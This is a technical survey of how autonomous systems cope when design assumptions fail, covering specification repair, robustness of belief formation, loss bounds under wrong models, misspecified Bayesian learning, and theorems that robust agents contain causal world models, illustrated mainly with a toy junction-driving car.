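One example from Georgescu and colleagues is an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared data channel. It must eventually grant each request, never grant two at once, and grant none while the channel is locked. The engineers assumed that the channel would never be locked, but it was. An earlier repair method deleted this assumption together with the guarantee that nobody gets access to a locked channel, so the new arbiter ignored the lock. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken the assumption from "never locked" to "unlocked infinitely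 often", which preserves all the guarantees.

Logic can't always determine the best way to change a specification. For example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and must not run when there is methane, and the engineers assumed that these conditions never occur together. If they do, one guarantee has to be relaxed in that situation. The method ranks one specification above another only when logic determines the order, and leaves other choices to people. Logic doesn't rank these two guarantees, so someone who knows that methane explodes has to decide which matters more. Here it helps to weaken a guarantee instead of deleting it, because requiring the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane keeps most of the original purpose.

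In all five case studies, the search found a specification that ranks above any that deletion alone could produce. It examined 4,571 candidate specifications for the mine pump and 831 for the arbiter, and Georgescu and colleagues recommend it only where there is no hard time limit. They also weaken assumptions as little as possible, because a bold guess based on one observation could later force them to give up more guarantees, but this makes the next unfamiliar event more likely to break the new assumptions too.

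A third option is to give the robot new abilities. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a robot that has to get from an assembly area to a loading area without entering the same region as an obstacle. The robot has one route, through an aisle, and assumes that the obstacle will stay where it is, in a walkway. The obstacle then moves into the aisle. The robot detects the violation, relaxes the assumption and finds that no strategy works with its existing skills. A repair program proposes a new skill, a route through the walkway, and the robot completes its task. With an earlier method, the user would have been asked to assume that the obstacle keeps leaving the aisle, and the robot would have waited. If the repair program finds no suitable skill, the recovery fails.

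The methods suit different kinds of violation. Meng and Kress-Gazit's robot can react at once because a moved obstacle breaks a safety assumption, and a single observation proves the violation. No observation can prove that a door has jammed permanently, so the method of Krishna and colleagues has to use probabilities. Krishna and colleagues' robot can, however, change strategy at the next step without computing anything new, while both kinds of repair need a new synthesis. The mine pump would have to do something safe until that synthesis finished.

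### A schedule of guarantees

For a single requirement, the tolerated set shows only whether the requirement still holds under each deviation. The table for the flat is more informative because it lists what the robot can still achieve with each combination of working doors. A system's robustness is then a list of what it guarantees under each deviation, and there need not be a single point at which the application domain becomes too different. The robot loses access to the bedroom first and the kitchen later, and the engineers can decide for each row whether what the robot can still do is better than the fallback.

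Such a schedule also has an advantage over a distance. Breaking another assumption can never add a guarantee, because any strategy that works with fewer assumptions also works with more. Distance from the design is less regular, since at the junction Ego failed with Other on tile 5 but not on tile 6, which is further from the design. However, the schedule can be very large. With 20 assumptions it has more than a million rows, whereas a schedule that only counts broken assumptions, as in the 2010 paper, needs 21 rows.

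Some systems degrade abruptly. Ego's goal level falls from 1 to 0 if fast cars pull away slowly or if the second colour reading is wrong. For Ego to still achieve something useful when only some assumptions hold, its engineers would have to give it a strategy for each case, such as driving straight on whenever the road may be icy.

A schedule also covers only assumptions that somebody has written down. Krishna and colleagues' method treats the possible moves as fixed and allows only assumptions about which events recur to fail. If builders replace the kitchen floor with an open stairwell, both doors still open as often as before, so every monitor's score stays close to 1 and the robot follows the strategy meant for when all the assumptions hold.

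## Robustness of the way beliefs are formed

Belief formation can fail in a new domain even when the strategy is sound. The cleaning robot believed that the kitchen still had a floor, so a better strategy would not have saved it from the open stairwell. The meaning of robustness is less clear for belief formation than for a strategy, because engineers might want any of four properties.

### Accuracy, adequacy, stability and correction

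Beliefs are accurate if they always contain the true world. They are adequate if a system that acts on them reaches the required goal level. They are stable if the system rarely changes its plan, and changes it early enough to carry out the new one. They are self-correcting if a false belief disappears after a limited number of observations.

Rakow's questions about timing, jitter and misclassification concern adequacy, and the wish to replan rarely and early concerns stability. The table compares four ways of forming beliefs at the junction as designed, where the requirement is to avoid collisions.

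| Ego believes that Other is | Accurate | Adequate | Stable | Self-correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whatever the latest reading suggests | only after the first step | yes | one change, at the last moment | yes, after one step |
| always slow | only for slow cars | yes | yes | no |
| always fast | only for fast cars | no | yes | no |
| always either slow or fast | yes | no, because Ego is undecided | yes | never false |

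An accurate system is guaranteed to choose the right action only if it is also decisive, meaning that one action is best in every world it considers possible. That action is then also best in the true world, because an accurate system counts the true world as possible. The last row shows that a system can be accurate but useless, because the more worlds it considers possible, the less likely it is that one action is best in all of them.

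Stability can conflict with correcting false beliefs. Ego's first belief at the junction is always false, and correcting it means changing the plan on tile 2, where Ego must turn or drive on. If Ego needed one step to prepare a turn, this correction would come too late.

Rakow also suggests a notion of commitment, which could require that some strategy that was best under the previous belief is still best under the new one. This requirement is too weak to capture stability. The strategy "turn if Other is fast, otherwise drive on" is best under both of Ego's beliefs, so Ego would count as committed even though it has just switched from planning a turn to driving on. A useful criterion would have to compare the planned actions.

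### The tolerated set of a belief formation

Of the four properties, adequacy determines whether Ego crashes, and it can be defined exactly. Let β be a fixed belief formation, n the required goal level, and W_d the design-time domain after a deviation d. The tolerated set of β is

T(β, n) = {d : in W_d, every strategy that takes only best actions under β reaches at least level n}.

This definition combines two published ideas but appears in neither source. Meira-Góes and colleagues collect the deviations that a fixed controller tolerates. Rakow's 2023 report gives a test for a fixed belief formation but applies it only to the design-time domain.

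Rakow's test requires a regular belief formation, in which finitely many patterns of observations determine the belief. At the junction, two patterns are enough to determine what Ego believes about Other's speed: "the latest reading is red" and "the latest reading is blue". The test then has three steps:

1. For each belief, find the actions that are best under it.
2. Build an automaton that reads Ego's observations and allows only the best actions under the resulting belief.
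3. Combine the automaton with the domain, and check whether every possible run meets the required goals.

Engineers can check whether β tolerates d by running the same test on W_d. Every run has to succeed because a belief may allow several best actions, and the system chooses among them.

Patterns also cover some histories for which Rakow's model provides no belief. No car looks red twice at the junction as designed, but the pattern "the latest reading is red" still covers a history in which one does. If a deviation produces a history that no pattern covers, the engineers have to add a pattern or provide a fallback.

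Each of Rakow's narrower questions concerns one family of deviations. For timing, the family contains readings that arrive one step late, two steps late and so on, and the tolerance is the longest delay up to which every member is in the set. Tolerances for jitter and misclassification are defined the same way, except that misclassification needs more than one number, as in the junction example.

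### The junction under eight changes

In the table below, Ego trusts its latest reading, as before. The sensor swaps red and blue when the cars are two or more tiles apart, except in the first two rows, where it swaps them for two steps regardless of distance.

| Deviation | Other is | Reading on tile 2 | Ego believes Other is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours stay swapped for two steps | slow, blue | red | fast | collision |
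| Colours stay swapped for two steps | fast, red | blue | slow | missed turn |
| Colour no longer indicates speed | slow, red | red | fast | collision |
| Colour no longer indicates speed | fast, blue | blue | slow | missed turn |
| Other starts on tile 5 | fast, red | red | fast | collision |
| Other starts on tile 5 | slow, blue | red | fast | turn completed |
| Other starts on tile 6 | fast, red | blue | slow | missed turn |
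| Other starts on tile 6 | slow, blue | red | fast | turn completed |

Ego is right about Other's speed in only one of the eight rows, and that row ends in a collision. In two other rows, Ego completes the turn because it is wrong about the speed. A slow car from tile 5 is still two tiles away when Ego reaches tile 2, so the sensor swaps the car's colour. Ego takes it for a fast car and turns, which happens to be safe because the car has only reached tile 3. An engineer who ranked these cases by whether Ego gets the speed right would put the collision above the two completed turns.

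If Other starts on tile 4, the direction of an error matters more than its frequency. Mistaking a fast car for a slow one loses a turn, while mistaking a slow car for a fast one causes a collision. A sensor that reads every red car as blue could therefore be wrong about half the traffic and still be in the tolerated set for "no collision", whereas one that can read even one blue car in a thousand as red at the moment of decision is outside that set.

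Two deviations that Ego does not tolerate separately can cancel each other out. Suppose slow cars are now red and fast cars blue, and the sensor swaps colours at every distance. A slow red car then looks blue, so Ego believes it is slow and drives on. A fast blue car looks red, so Ego turns. Either change alone would cause collisions. Meira-Góes and colleagues model deviations as added arrows, so a controller that tolerates a deviation also tolerates every part of it. This does not hold here because each change replaces normal behaviour instead of adding to it.

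### What it costs to drop a hard belief

The collision with the fast car from tile 5 could not happen if Ego took that starting tile into account. Ego can represent this case, since its list of possible worlds includes starts on tiles 4, 5 and 6. But one of its hard beliefs is that Other is never beyond tile 4, which excludes the true world from every belief Ego may form.

Suppose the engineers delete this hard belief, and Ego now considers all three starting tiles while still trusting its latest colour reading. On tile 2, its best action depends on a position that its broken distance sensor cannot measure:

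| Believed starting tile | Best action if Other looks red (fast) | Best action if Other looks blue (slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | turn | drive on |
| 5 | drive on | turn |
| 6 | turn | turn |

Rakow's definition of a best strategy and the algorithm in the proof sketch give different results here, as they do when the sensor reports no colour. The definition leaves Ego undecided at every junction, because no single action is best in all three worlds for either colour. The algorithm makes Ego drive on every time, because only driving on guarantees level 1 in all three. This time the sensor works as designed, and the engineers have only made Ego more cautious. Rakow avoids such cases in the 2023 report by assuming that the belief formation never leaves the system undecided, which would rule out this cautious version of Ego.

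On either reading, Ego no longer turns in front of fast cars from tile 4, as it did when the hard belief substituted for the distance sensor. If it drives on every time, its goal level is still 1, so Rakow's measure does not capture the loss.

Ego could recover some of the turns by forming its beliefs from both colour readings. The first reading is always swapped, and the second is swapped only if Other is still at least two tiles away. If the colour stays the same, Other started on tile 5 or 6, and turning is always safe. If it changes from red to blue, Other is a slow car from tile 4, and Ego has to drive on. If it changes from blue to red, Other is a fast car from tile 4 or 5, and Ego has to drive on because it can't tell which. So Ego still never turns in the design-time domain. This way of forming beliefs also depends on the sensor's fault, since with a working sensor a fast car from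 tile 5 would look red twice and Ego would turn into its path.

### Safe and stable belief in philosophy

Philosophers have long asked what separates knowledge from a belief that is true by luck. In Alvin Goldman's 1976 example, Henry drives through countryside full of barn façades that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of any façade.

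Ernest Sosa's notion of safety explains this verdict. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held it while it was false, that is, if it is true in all nearby worlds in which the person holds it. Suppose some slow cars in a town are red, and Ego happens to meet a fast red one. Ego forms the true belief that the car is fast, then turns without trouble, but this belief is no safer than Henry's. One successful test drive is therefore weak evidence that Ego's way of forming beliefs is robust.

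Sosa's definition of safety does not specify which worlds count as nearby. Engineers can replace "nearby" with an explicit set of deviations, and safety then means accuracy across that set. They can also require safety only for some beliefs. In the design-time domain, Ego's belief that a car is fast needs to be safe because it leads Ego to turn, while a false belief that a car is slow only makes Ego miss a chance to turn.

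Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, who work on the logic of belief change, use "safe belief" differently, to mean a belief that no true information would remove. Suppose that Ego, without its hard belief about tile 4, sees a red car and assigns probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4% to Other having started on tiles 4, 5 and 6 respectively. Ego believes that turning would not cause a collision, since this is true in the most plausible world. Other started on tile 6, so the belief is true. If a traffic control system truthfully reports that Other did not start on tile 4, the most plausible start becomes tile 5, in which case turning would cause a collision, so Ego gives up its true belief. The belief was therefore not safe in this sense, although it would have been if Other had started on tile 4.

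In Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, a proposition is stable if its probability stays above a threshold, such as one half, whatever compatible evidence arrives. In the example, "turning is harmless" has a probability of 94%, but this falls to 40% if Ego learns that Other did not start on tile 4. "Other started on tile 4" is less probable, at 90%, but more stable, because evidence that rules out other tiles can only raise its probability. Under this theory, Ego may believe whatever follows from a stable proposition, so it may still believe that turning is harmless until it learns that Other started on a different tile.

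Neither kind of stability protects Ego from sensor errors. Baltag and Smets consider only true information, so their stability does not cover a swapped colour reading, which is false. Leitgeb allows evidence to be false but does not specify how late a belief may change, which is one of the two things Rakow wants stability to cover.

### Loss bounds for wrong models and wrong priors

With probabilities and costs, engineers can ask for something weaker than a guaranteed goal level, namely that a system loses little by planning with a wrong model. For systems that see their true state, Lobel and Parr limit this loss to 180ε for a discount factor of 0.9, where ε is the error in the transition probabilities. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, prove a bound for systems that have only sensor readings and may use their whole history:

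loss ≤ 2C · γ/(1 − γ)² · δ

Here C is the largest absolute cost per step, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the largest total variation between the true and assumed transition probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2 (so δ = 2ε). The proof uses the fact that after k steps, the probabilities of whole histories in the two models differ by at most k times the one-step error. If costs lie between 0 and 1, engineers can subtract one half from each without changing which strategy is best. C is then one half, and for γ = 0.9 the bound is again 180ε, so imperfect sensors do not worsen the guarantee.

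However, the bound assumes that the system has a correct model of its sensors. It covers a change in how Other moves, but not a sensor that swaps colours for longer than expected. Engineers could treat the colour reading as part of the state, which would make the swap a change in the transitions. But if the reading is always wrong when the model has it always right, it is at the maximum total variation distance from the model. The bound then guarantees nothing, because it permits a loss of 180 on a scale of 10.

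A wrong prior (the probabilities assigned to the starting state) does less damage because the error enters only once. If the prior is off by ε and total costs lie between 0 and 10, the expected cost of any strategy changes by at most 10ε. The expected cost of a strategy optimised for the wrong prior is therefore at most 20ε higher than that of the best strategy for the true prior.

Total variation is a strict measure of closeness, though, and a design model that is close to reality only by a weaker measure can lead to large errors. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, give an example with a sensor that reports only whether a value is below one half. If the values are distances, the design model puts an object at either 0.49 or 1 metre, with equal probability. The system can tell the two cases apart, so it always estimates the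 distance correctly. But if the nearer position is really 0.50 metres, the sensor reports "far" in both cases. The system then always estimates 1 metre, and half the time it is wrong by 50 centimetres because of a shift of one centimetre. Its average squared error is 0.125, twice that of a fixed estimate of 0.75 metres. A smaller shift across the threshold would do just as much harm.

The sharp threshold causes the problem. Kara and Yüksel show that if the sensor adds noise with a continuous density, such as Gaussian noise, and the costs are bounded and continuous, small shifts in the prior change the best achievable cost only slightly. Under a stronger smoothness condition, the change is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the priors. A noisy sensor can therefore make a system more robust to a wrong prior than a precise sensor with a sharp cut-off would, although it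 may also make the system perform worse in the conditions it was designed for.

These results also affect models that engineers learn from data. If engineers use the recorded values of a continuous quantity as its distribution, the total variation distance from the true distribution stays at its maximum however many values they record. They need to smooth the estimate, or show that the sensors and cost functions meet the conditions under which a weaker measure of distance suffices.

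A system's forecast of its own cost can also be wrong when its strategy is the best possible. In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the system has to guess a quantity without any useful reading. In reality, the quantity keeps jumping between −1 and 1. In the design model, it lands just short of −1 or 1, then returns to 0 and stays there. After the first step, the best guess is 0 in both cases, but with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected cost is about 0.9 in the design model and 9 in reality. Engineers who used the forecast to decide whether a fallback would do better could therefore make the wrong choice.

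### Learning when the truth is not on the list

Observations can often correct a wrong prior. Kara and Yüksel mention research on when a filter, a program that estimates a hidden state from measurements, recovers from a wrong prior. The conditions often require that the effect of the process's starting state fades over time, or that the wrong prior is suitably related to the true one. But ordinary Bayesian updating can never raise a world's probability from zero, and a hard belief gives probability zero to the worlds it excludes.

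Robert Berk worked out what happens when none of the options is true. Consider a delivery robot that waits for a lift only if the chance that it arrives within a minute exceeds 60%, and otherwise takes a ramp. The true chance is 50%, but the robot's list contains only 20% and 70%, which it initially considers equally likely. It records every lift, whether or not it waits. After 50 lifts, of which 25 arrived in time, the odds in favour of 70% are

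(0.7/0.2)²⁵ × (0.3/0.8)²⁵ ≈ 900 to 1.

This result is typical because the logarithm of the odds has the same value on average. In about one run in six, however, the first 50 lifts favour 20% instead. After 500 lifts, the evidence favours 20% in only about 0.3% of runs. Over many more lifts, the robot becomes certain that the chance is 70%, although the true chance is 50%.

The belief settles on the option with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse an option predicts the data, on average, than the truth does. It is 0.087 for 70% and 0.223 for 20%, and multiplying the difference by the 50 observations gives the logarithm of 900. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends this result to models with infinitely many parameters and calculates how fast the belief concentrates.

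The option that predicts best need not lead to the best action. The robot settles on 70% and therefore always waits, but it should take the ramp because the true chance is 50%. It would have chosen correctly if it had settled on 20%, even though 20% is further from the truth. If the threshold had been 40% instead of 60%, the belief in 70% would have led to the right action. If the list had also contained 50%, the same 50 observations would typically have favoured it over 70% by about 78 to 1. More data can correct a false belief only if the list contains an option that predicts better.

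A wrong list can make the belief unstable as well as inaccurate. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that the belief ends up confined to a set of options, which may have more than one member, and that it need not converge. Suppose the robot's list contains 30% and 70%, which fit a true chance of 50% equally well. Each prompt lift shifts the odds towards 70%, and each late one shifts them back by the same factor. The robot becomes almost certain of one option, then of the other, and never stops switching.

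Learning is harder still when the system's actions influence the data. The timid car that concludes nobody gives way is in what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Its action is best given its belief, and its belief is the best available fit to the data its action produces. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes a 1991 result by Yaw Nyarko in which an agent with a wrong model keeps switching actions forever, because the data from each action make another one look better.

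A car could fall into such a cycle if 70% of drivers give way to it when it drives cautiously but only 20% when it drives assertively. If the car assumes that the rate is either 70% or 20% however it drives, cautious driving convinces it that most drivers give way, so it becomes assertive. Few drivers then give way, and it becomes cautious again. Because a system in such a cycle does not settle on one action, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) tracks how often the system takes each action. For models with one unknown number, its method can largely determine from a simple diagram whether behaviour converges.

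Even a tiny error can prevent learning when agents learn from one another. Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2020 that if agents are slightly wrong about the mix of other people's tastes, they can all become certain of the same conclusion whatever the truth is. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), agents are slightly wrong about how they observe others, mistaking a missing record for a definite action, and the resulting errors persist. Arbitrarily small mistakes of this kind can prevent learning even in settings where agents with a correct model would find the truth.

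Each setting may still tolerate some small error, but no single tolerance works for all settings. This kind of learning therefore cannot have a bound like 180ε, where one constant applies to every model. This is a concern for fleets of cars that infer road conditions from how other cars drive.

### Design illusions

Engineers can also hold on to false beliefs about the systems they build. In *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design*, Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni (2026) use the term "design illusion" for continued reliance on an assumption that has turned out to be false, and the unjustified confidence in the design that this reliance produces. An illusion differs from a programming error because the program does what its designers intended.

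One example is a Crazyflie, a very small drone that was supposed to follow the walls of a flat while staying at least 200 millimetres away from them. It kept hitting the wall, although the developers found no fault in the program. In one case, its localisation system reported a distance of 210 millimetres when the true distance was 190. The same 20-millimetre error would have been harmless half a metre from the wall, so the drone's belief about its distance was inadequate mainly because it was flying close to the 200-millimetre limit.

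The drone's belief also stayed the same when it should have changed. The drone still estimated that it was keeping the required distance while the real distance shrank until it crashed. An extra margin of 20 millimetres would only have delayed the crash. Di Placido and colleagues suggest that the drone keep a larger estimated distance whenever its localisation error grows, which requires a reliable estimate of that error.

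Di Placido and colleagues propose that engineers collect the assumptions in their models and code, then look in operating data for repeated failures that they can trace to one of those assumptions. The engineers would record when the assumption fails and what happens as a result, and use this record in later designs. The proposal is still a concept, and the researchers note that unwritten assumptions remain hard to extract automatically.

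Cignarale and Kuznets (2023), in *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery*, want the system to make such corrections itself. They distinguish between the beliefs an agent forms from experience and its prior beliefs about how the whole system is designed, and argue that repairing design errors during operation means changing the prior beliefs. For Ego, this would mean deleting the hard belief that Other is never beyond tile 4. Ego cannot discover the error alone because its distance sensor is broken, but a traffic control system could report a car on tile 5. Ego would then avoid the collision but lose the turns that the hard belief made possible.

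## What a system must know to act well across domains

A system can act well on poor beliefs. In Rakow's earlier example, the two mistakes about colour cancel out at the junction as designed, but they may not in another domain. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems about how much a system must know, in some form, to act well in many domains.

### Which differences matter

No model can include everything, so engineers must choose which features to include. Damm and Finkbeiner (2011), in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, call the set of included features the model's perimeter and ask when extending it is worthwhile. Their example is a driver assistance system that must keep the car safe and, with lower priority, avoid braking. The first model has no lanes, so a car that doesn't brake after an obstacle warning may either end up in danger or pass safely in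 the other lane. Never braking is therefore risky, braking after every warning may be unnecessary, and neither strategy is clearly better. The engineers then add lanes, with warnings only for obstacles in the car's own lane. Braking after every warning is now the best strategy in every situation. A burst tyre can still put the car in danger, but no other strategy would prevent that.

Damm and Finkbeiner call a world model optimal if it has a strategy that would stay dominant, among strategies with the same sensors, whatever detail the engineers added. An algorithm can check this. However, added detail may only narrow down what the coarser model already allows, so an optimal world model protects against missing detail but not against false assumptions. Lanes count as such detail because the first model left both outcomes open. Ice at the junction does not, because in the design-time domain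 a fast Other always covers two tiles in its first step.

Rakow applies a similar idea to the system's beliefs. A belief formation "conserves the relevant" if the system can do as well with its beliefs as it could with full access to the truth. The weak version requires this of at least one rule for turning beliefs into actions, while the strong version requires it of every strategy that takes only the best actions according to the beliefs. The car that trusts its colour-swapping sensor satisfies the weak version, since its engineers can reverse the rule. It fails the strong version, which is the one that matters for a system that decides for itself.

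Rakow then looks for the smallest combinations of hard beliefs, observations and possible beliefs that are sufficient. In one example, a car must work out its average acceleration, and rain disturbs its position readings but not its speed readings. Speed and time are the only minimal set of observations. If the car has the hard belief that it will not rain, position and time work equally well.

This example also shows that choosing a minimal set of observations can make a system less robust. A car that observes only position and time fails on a wet day, when one with all three observations would have coped. Rakow's analysis rejects the larger set because it contains more than the task needs. Engineers can avoid this problem by running the analysis on the design-time domain together with every deviation they want the car to tolerate.

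*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) defines two domains as control-equivalent if, for every goal under consideration and in every state, the same actions are near-optimal in both. A junction with green lampposts is control-equivalent to one with grey lampposts. A town where fast cars are red is not control-equivalent to one where fast cars are blue, because Ego can safely turn in front of a red car only in the second town.

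Even so, Ego may not need to know which town it is in. If its only goal is to avoid collisions, driving straight on is a good action in both towns. Ego needs to find out where it is only if no single action is good enough in both.

### Telling incompatible domains apart

Suppose Ego's goals include the turn, and every car it meets is red. In the first town these cars are fast, so Ego should turn. In the second they are slow, so it should drive on. If Ego's memory is the same in both towns when it reaches tile 2, it will act the same way in both and be wrong in one.

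Yamin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem concerns two domains with a shared state that every sufficiently good strategy reaches, t steps after the start, with probability at least ρ. In that state, the good actions for one domain are all different from the good actions for the other, and each is worth at least g more than any action that isn't good. The system receives no information about the domain except through its own experience. If it loses at most ε in each domain compared with the best strategy there, then the probability distributions of its memory contents in the shared state must differ between the domains by a total variation of at least

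1 − 2ε/(ργᵗg),

where γ is the discount factor. (The theorem also allows the system to reach the state at different times in the two domains.) The proof has three steps:

1. Each wrong action in the shared state costs at least g, discounted by γᵗ, and the system reaches the state with probability at least ρ. A system that loses at most ε therefore chooses wrongly there with probability at most η = ε/(ργᵗg).
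2. The system's action depends only on its goal and its memory. In the first domain, its memory must lead to an action that is good there with probability at least 1 − η. In the second domain, those same actions are all wrong, so its memory may lead to them with probability at most η.
3. Two distributions that give some outcome probabilities at least 1 − 2η apart have a total variation of at least 1 − 2η.

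For example, suppose Ego is certain to reach the state after one step, the discount factor is 0.9, the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and Ego loses at most 0.1. Then η is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the memory distributions must differ by about 0.78. Someone who saw only Ego's memory could guess the town correctly about 89% of the time. If only half the cars were red, the required difference would fall to 0.56. It also falls if the decision comes later, because discounting reduces the loss from late mistakes. If Ego is certain to reach the state but only after ten steps, the required difference is 0.43, and from sixteen steps onwards the theorem doesn't require the distributions to differ at all.

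Engineers can also use the theorem in reverse. If nothing Ego observes before tile 2 depends on the town, its memory can't differ between the towns, and its loss in at least one of them must be 0.45 or more. Training can't lower this bound, so the engineers have to give Ego a way to learn the colour code before tile 2, such as a map or a chance to watch earlier cars.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate the theorem in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. An agent can see whether it should reach the upper or the lower end, but not whether its "up" and "down" actions work normally or in reverse. The researchers trained each type of agent eight times, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from the agent's internal state at the fork, and whether a small network could predict the next state from it. The last column compares the network's error rate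 with that of always guessing the most common next state.

| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified on later visits | Prediction errors at the fork (simple guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% (28%) |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% (47%) |
| Recurrent network, states only | 75% | 97% | 17% (46%) |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% (48%) |
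| No memory, but receives the domain as an input | 100% | not reported | 0% (50%) |

The classifier did no better than chance on an agent's first visit to the fork, because nothing in the corridor depends on the domain. The agents with memory learned the domain by trying one arm and coming back. This works in ForkWorld because the penalty for a wrong turn is only 0.01 per step, but Ego's first wrong turn at its junction may cause a collision.

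A system needs only one bit of memory to tell two domains apart, which is far less than a model of the world. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem assumes a stronger condition, that the system's memory is sufficient to predict the values of its actions for a rich enough set of one-step test goals. An approximate model of what each action does next can then be computed from that memory. Success at the task is a poor guide to how good this model is. Of the agents that had to infer the domain, the one that saw the last three steps succeeded most often, but among those with memory, its internal state improved the predictions least.

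### Low regret under many shifts

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a much larger range of domains and reaches a stronger conclusion. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. It predicts what happens when something outside the system changes a variable, which a record of correlations does not.

At the junction, red cars are always fast in the design-time domain. Suppose someone then paints every car red, and the engineers tell Ego. If a car's speed influences its colour, perhaps because owners of fast cars prefer red, many of the red cars are now slow, and Ego should ignore colour. If colour somehow influences speed instead, every car is now fast, and Ego should always turn. The design-time data fit both explanations equally well, so Ego can't learn from them alone how to respond to the new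 paint.

In the theorem, a system makes one decision, based on what it can observe, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it in a way that doesn't depend on other variables, or a random mixture of such interventions. If the system decides optimally under every such shift, one can infer the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the utility from its decisions alone.

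A small example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose Ego has no colour sensor. Turning is worth 1 if Other is fast and −9 if Other is slow, and driving on is worth 0, so turning is better only if the chance that Other is slow is below 10%. The engineers announce a series of shifts in which Other behaves as usual with probability q and is otherwise forced to be fast. As they raise q from 0, Ego turns until q reaches 0.2, then switches to driving on. An outsider can infer that 0.2 times the usual chance that Other is slow equals 10%, so the usual chance is 50%. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole model.

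The theorem also covers systems that are only nearly optimal. Regret is the expected utility that a system loses compared with the best decision. If Ego's regret may be as large as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.18 and q = 0.22, and the outsider can only conclude that between 45% and 56% of cars are slow. In general, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret while regret is small, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under any shift of this kind that the system knows about.

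The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect the utility. This suits a weather forecast better than a car. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the assumption, so that the result also covers systems such as an industrial robot that moves things around.
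- The best decision depends on the domain. If one decision rule were optimal everywhere, a system could follow it without knowing anything about the causes.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions. For example, if a variable affects only how widely another one varies, and this leaves the expected utility unchanged, no decision will ever reveal its influence.

Richens and Everitt also tested the reconstruction on simulated decisions in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They measured how the errors in the recovered structure and probabilities depended on the regret, with random guessing as a baseline. This is evidence about the reconstruction method in very small environments that fit the theorem, not about how often trained systems achieve low regret under so many shifts.

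### New goals in the same domain

A related theorem keeps the domain fixed and varies the goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider systems that can pursue any goal made up of a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. If a system succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible strategy, its choices determine every transition probability P of its environment with an error of at most

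√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses the system's choices between goals to estimate how likely outcomes are in its environment. Suppose a robot must attempt a grasp ten times and can choose one of two goals, either that at most k attempts succeed or that more than k do. Its first action commits it to one of them. If it prefers "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards, the grasp must succeed about 70% of the time.

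For a transition with a probability of 0.5, goals with 101 subgoals and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The same limit applies to a system that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best strategy if its goals have 901 subgoals. Even fairly unreliable systems must therefore contain an accurate model if their goals have enough subgoals. However, Richens and colleagues also prove that a system can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

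They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered models still had a low average error. This error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of subgoals the agents could handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to systems that act partly at random. Randomising therefore doesn't remove the need for a world model, although the proof for random systems requires a δ below one half.

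A system needs to know more to act well in a new domain than to pursue a new goal in the same domain. Suppose an agent, Ego, is travelling through a town. The colour and speed of the next car appear at the same moment, so Ego's model of transitions only needs to predict how often each combination occurs. That model is enough for any new destination in the same town. But if someone repaints the cars, Ego also needs to know whether colour influences speed, which can't be determined from the model.

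### What the theorems leave open

Richens and Everitt assume that the system knows which shift has occurred. This assumption limits how much a causal model helps in practice. For example, Ego might know exactly how to respond to repainted cars and still crash because it doesn't know that the cars have been repainted. The assumption does not weaken their conclusion about what a system must know, because a system that copes without this information could also receive it and ignore it.

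*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses this problem by having the system keep a joint belief about its current state and its domain. The paper shows that, for a fixed number of steps, the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods for partly observed environments need. However, the belief covers only domains that the engineers have described. If the true domain is missing, the system has the same problem as the delivery robot whose list of probabilities omitted the correct one.

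The theorem's set of shifts also includes interventions on every variable in the environment, which is far more than most engineers would ask a system to handle. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer shifts still requires knowing part of the causal model, but they don't calculate how much. If Ego only has to cope with Other starting on tile 4, 5 or 6, the theorem doesn't establish what Ego must know about anything else.

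Nor does the theorem cover shifts that add variables to the environment, such as the arrival of cyclists at the junction.

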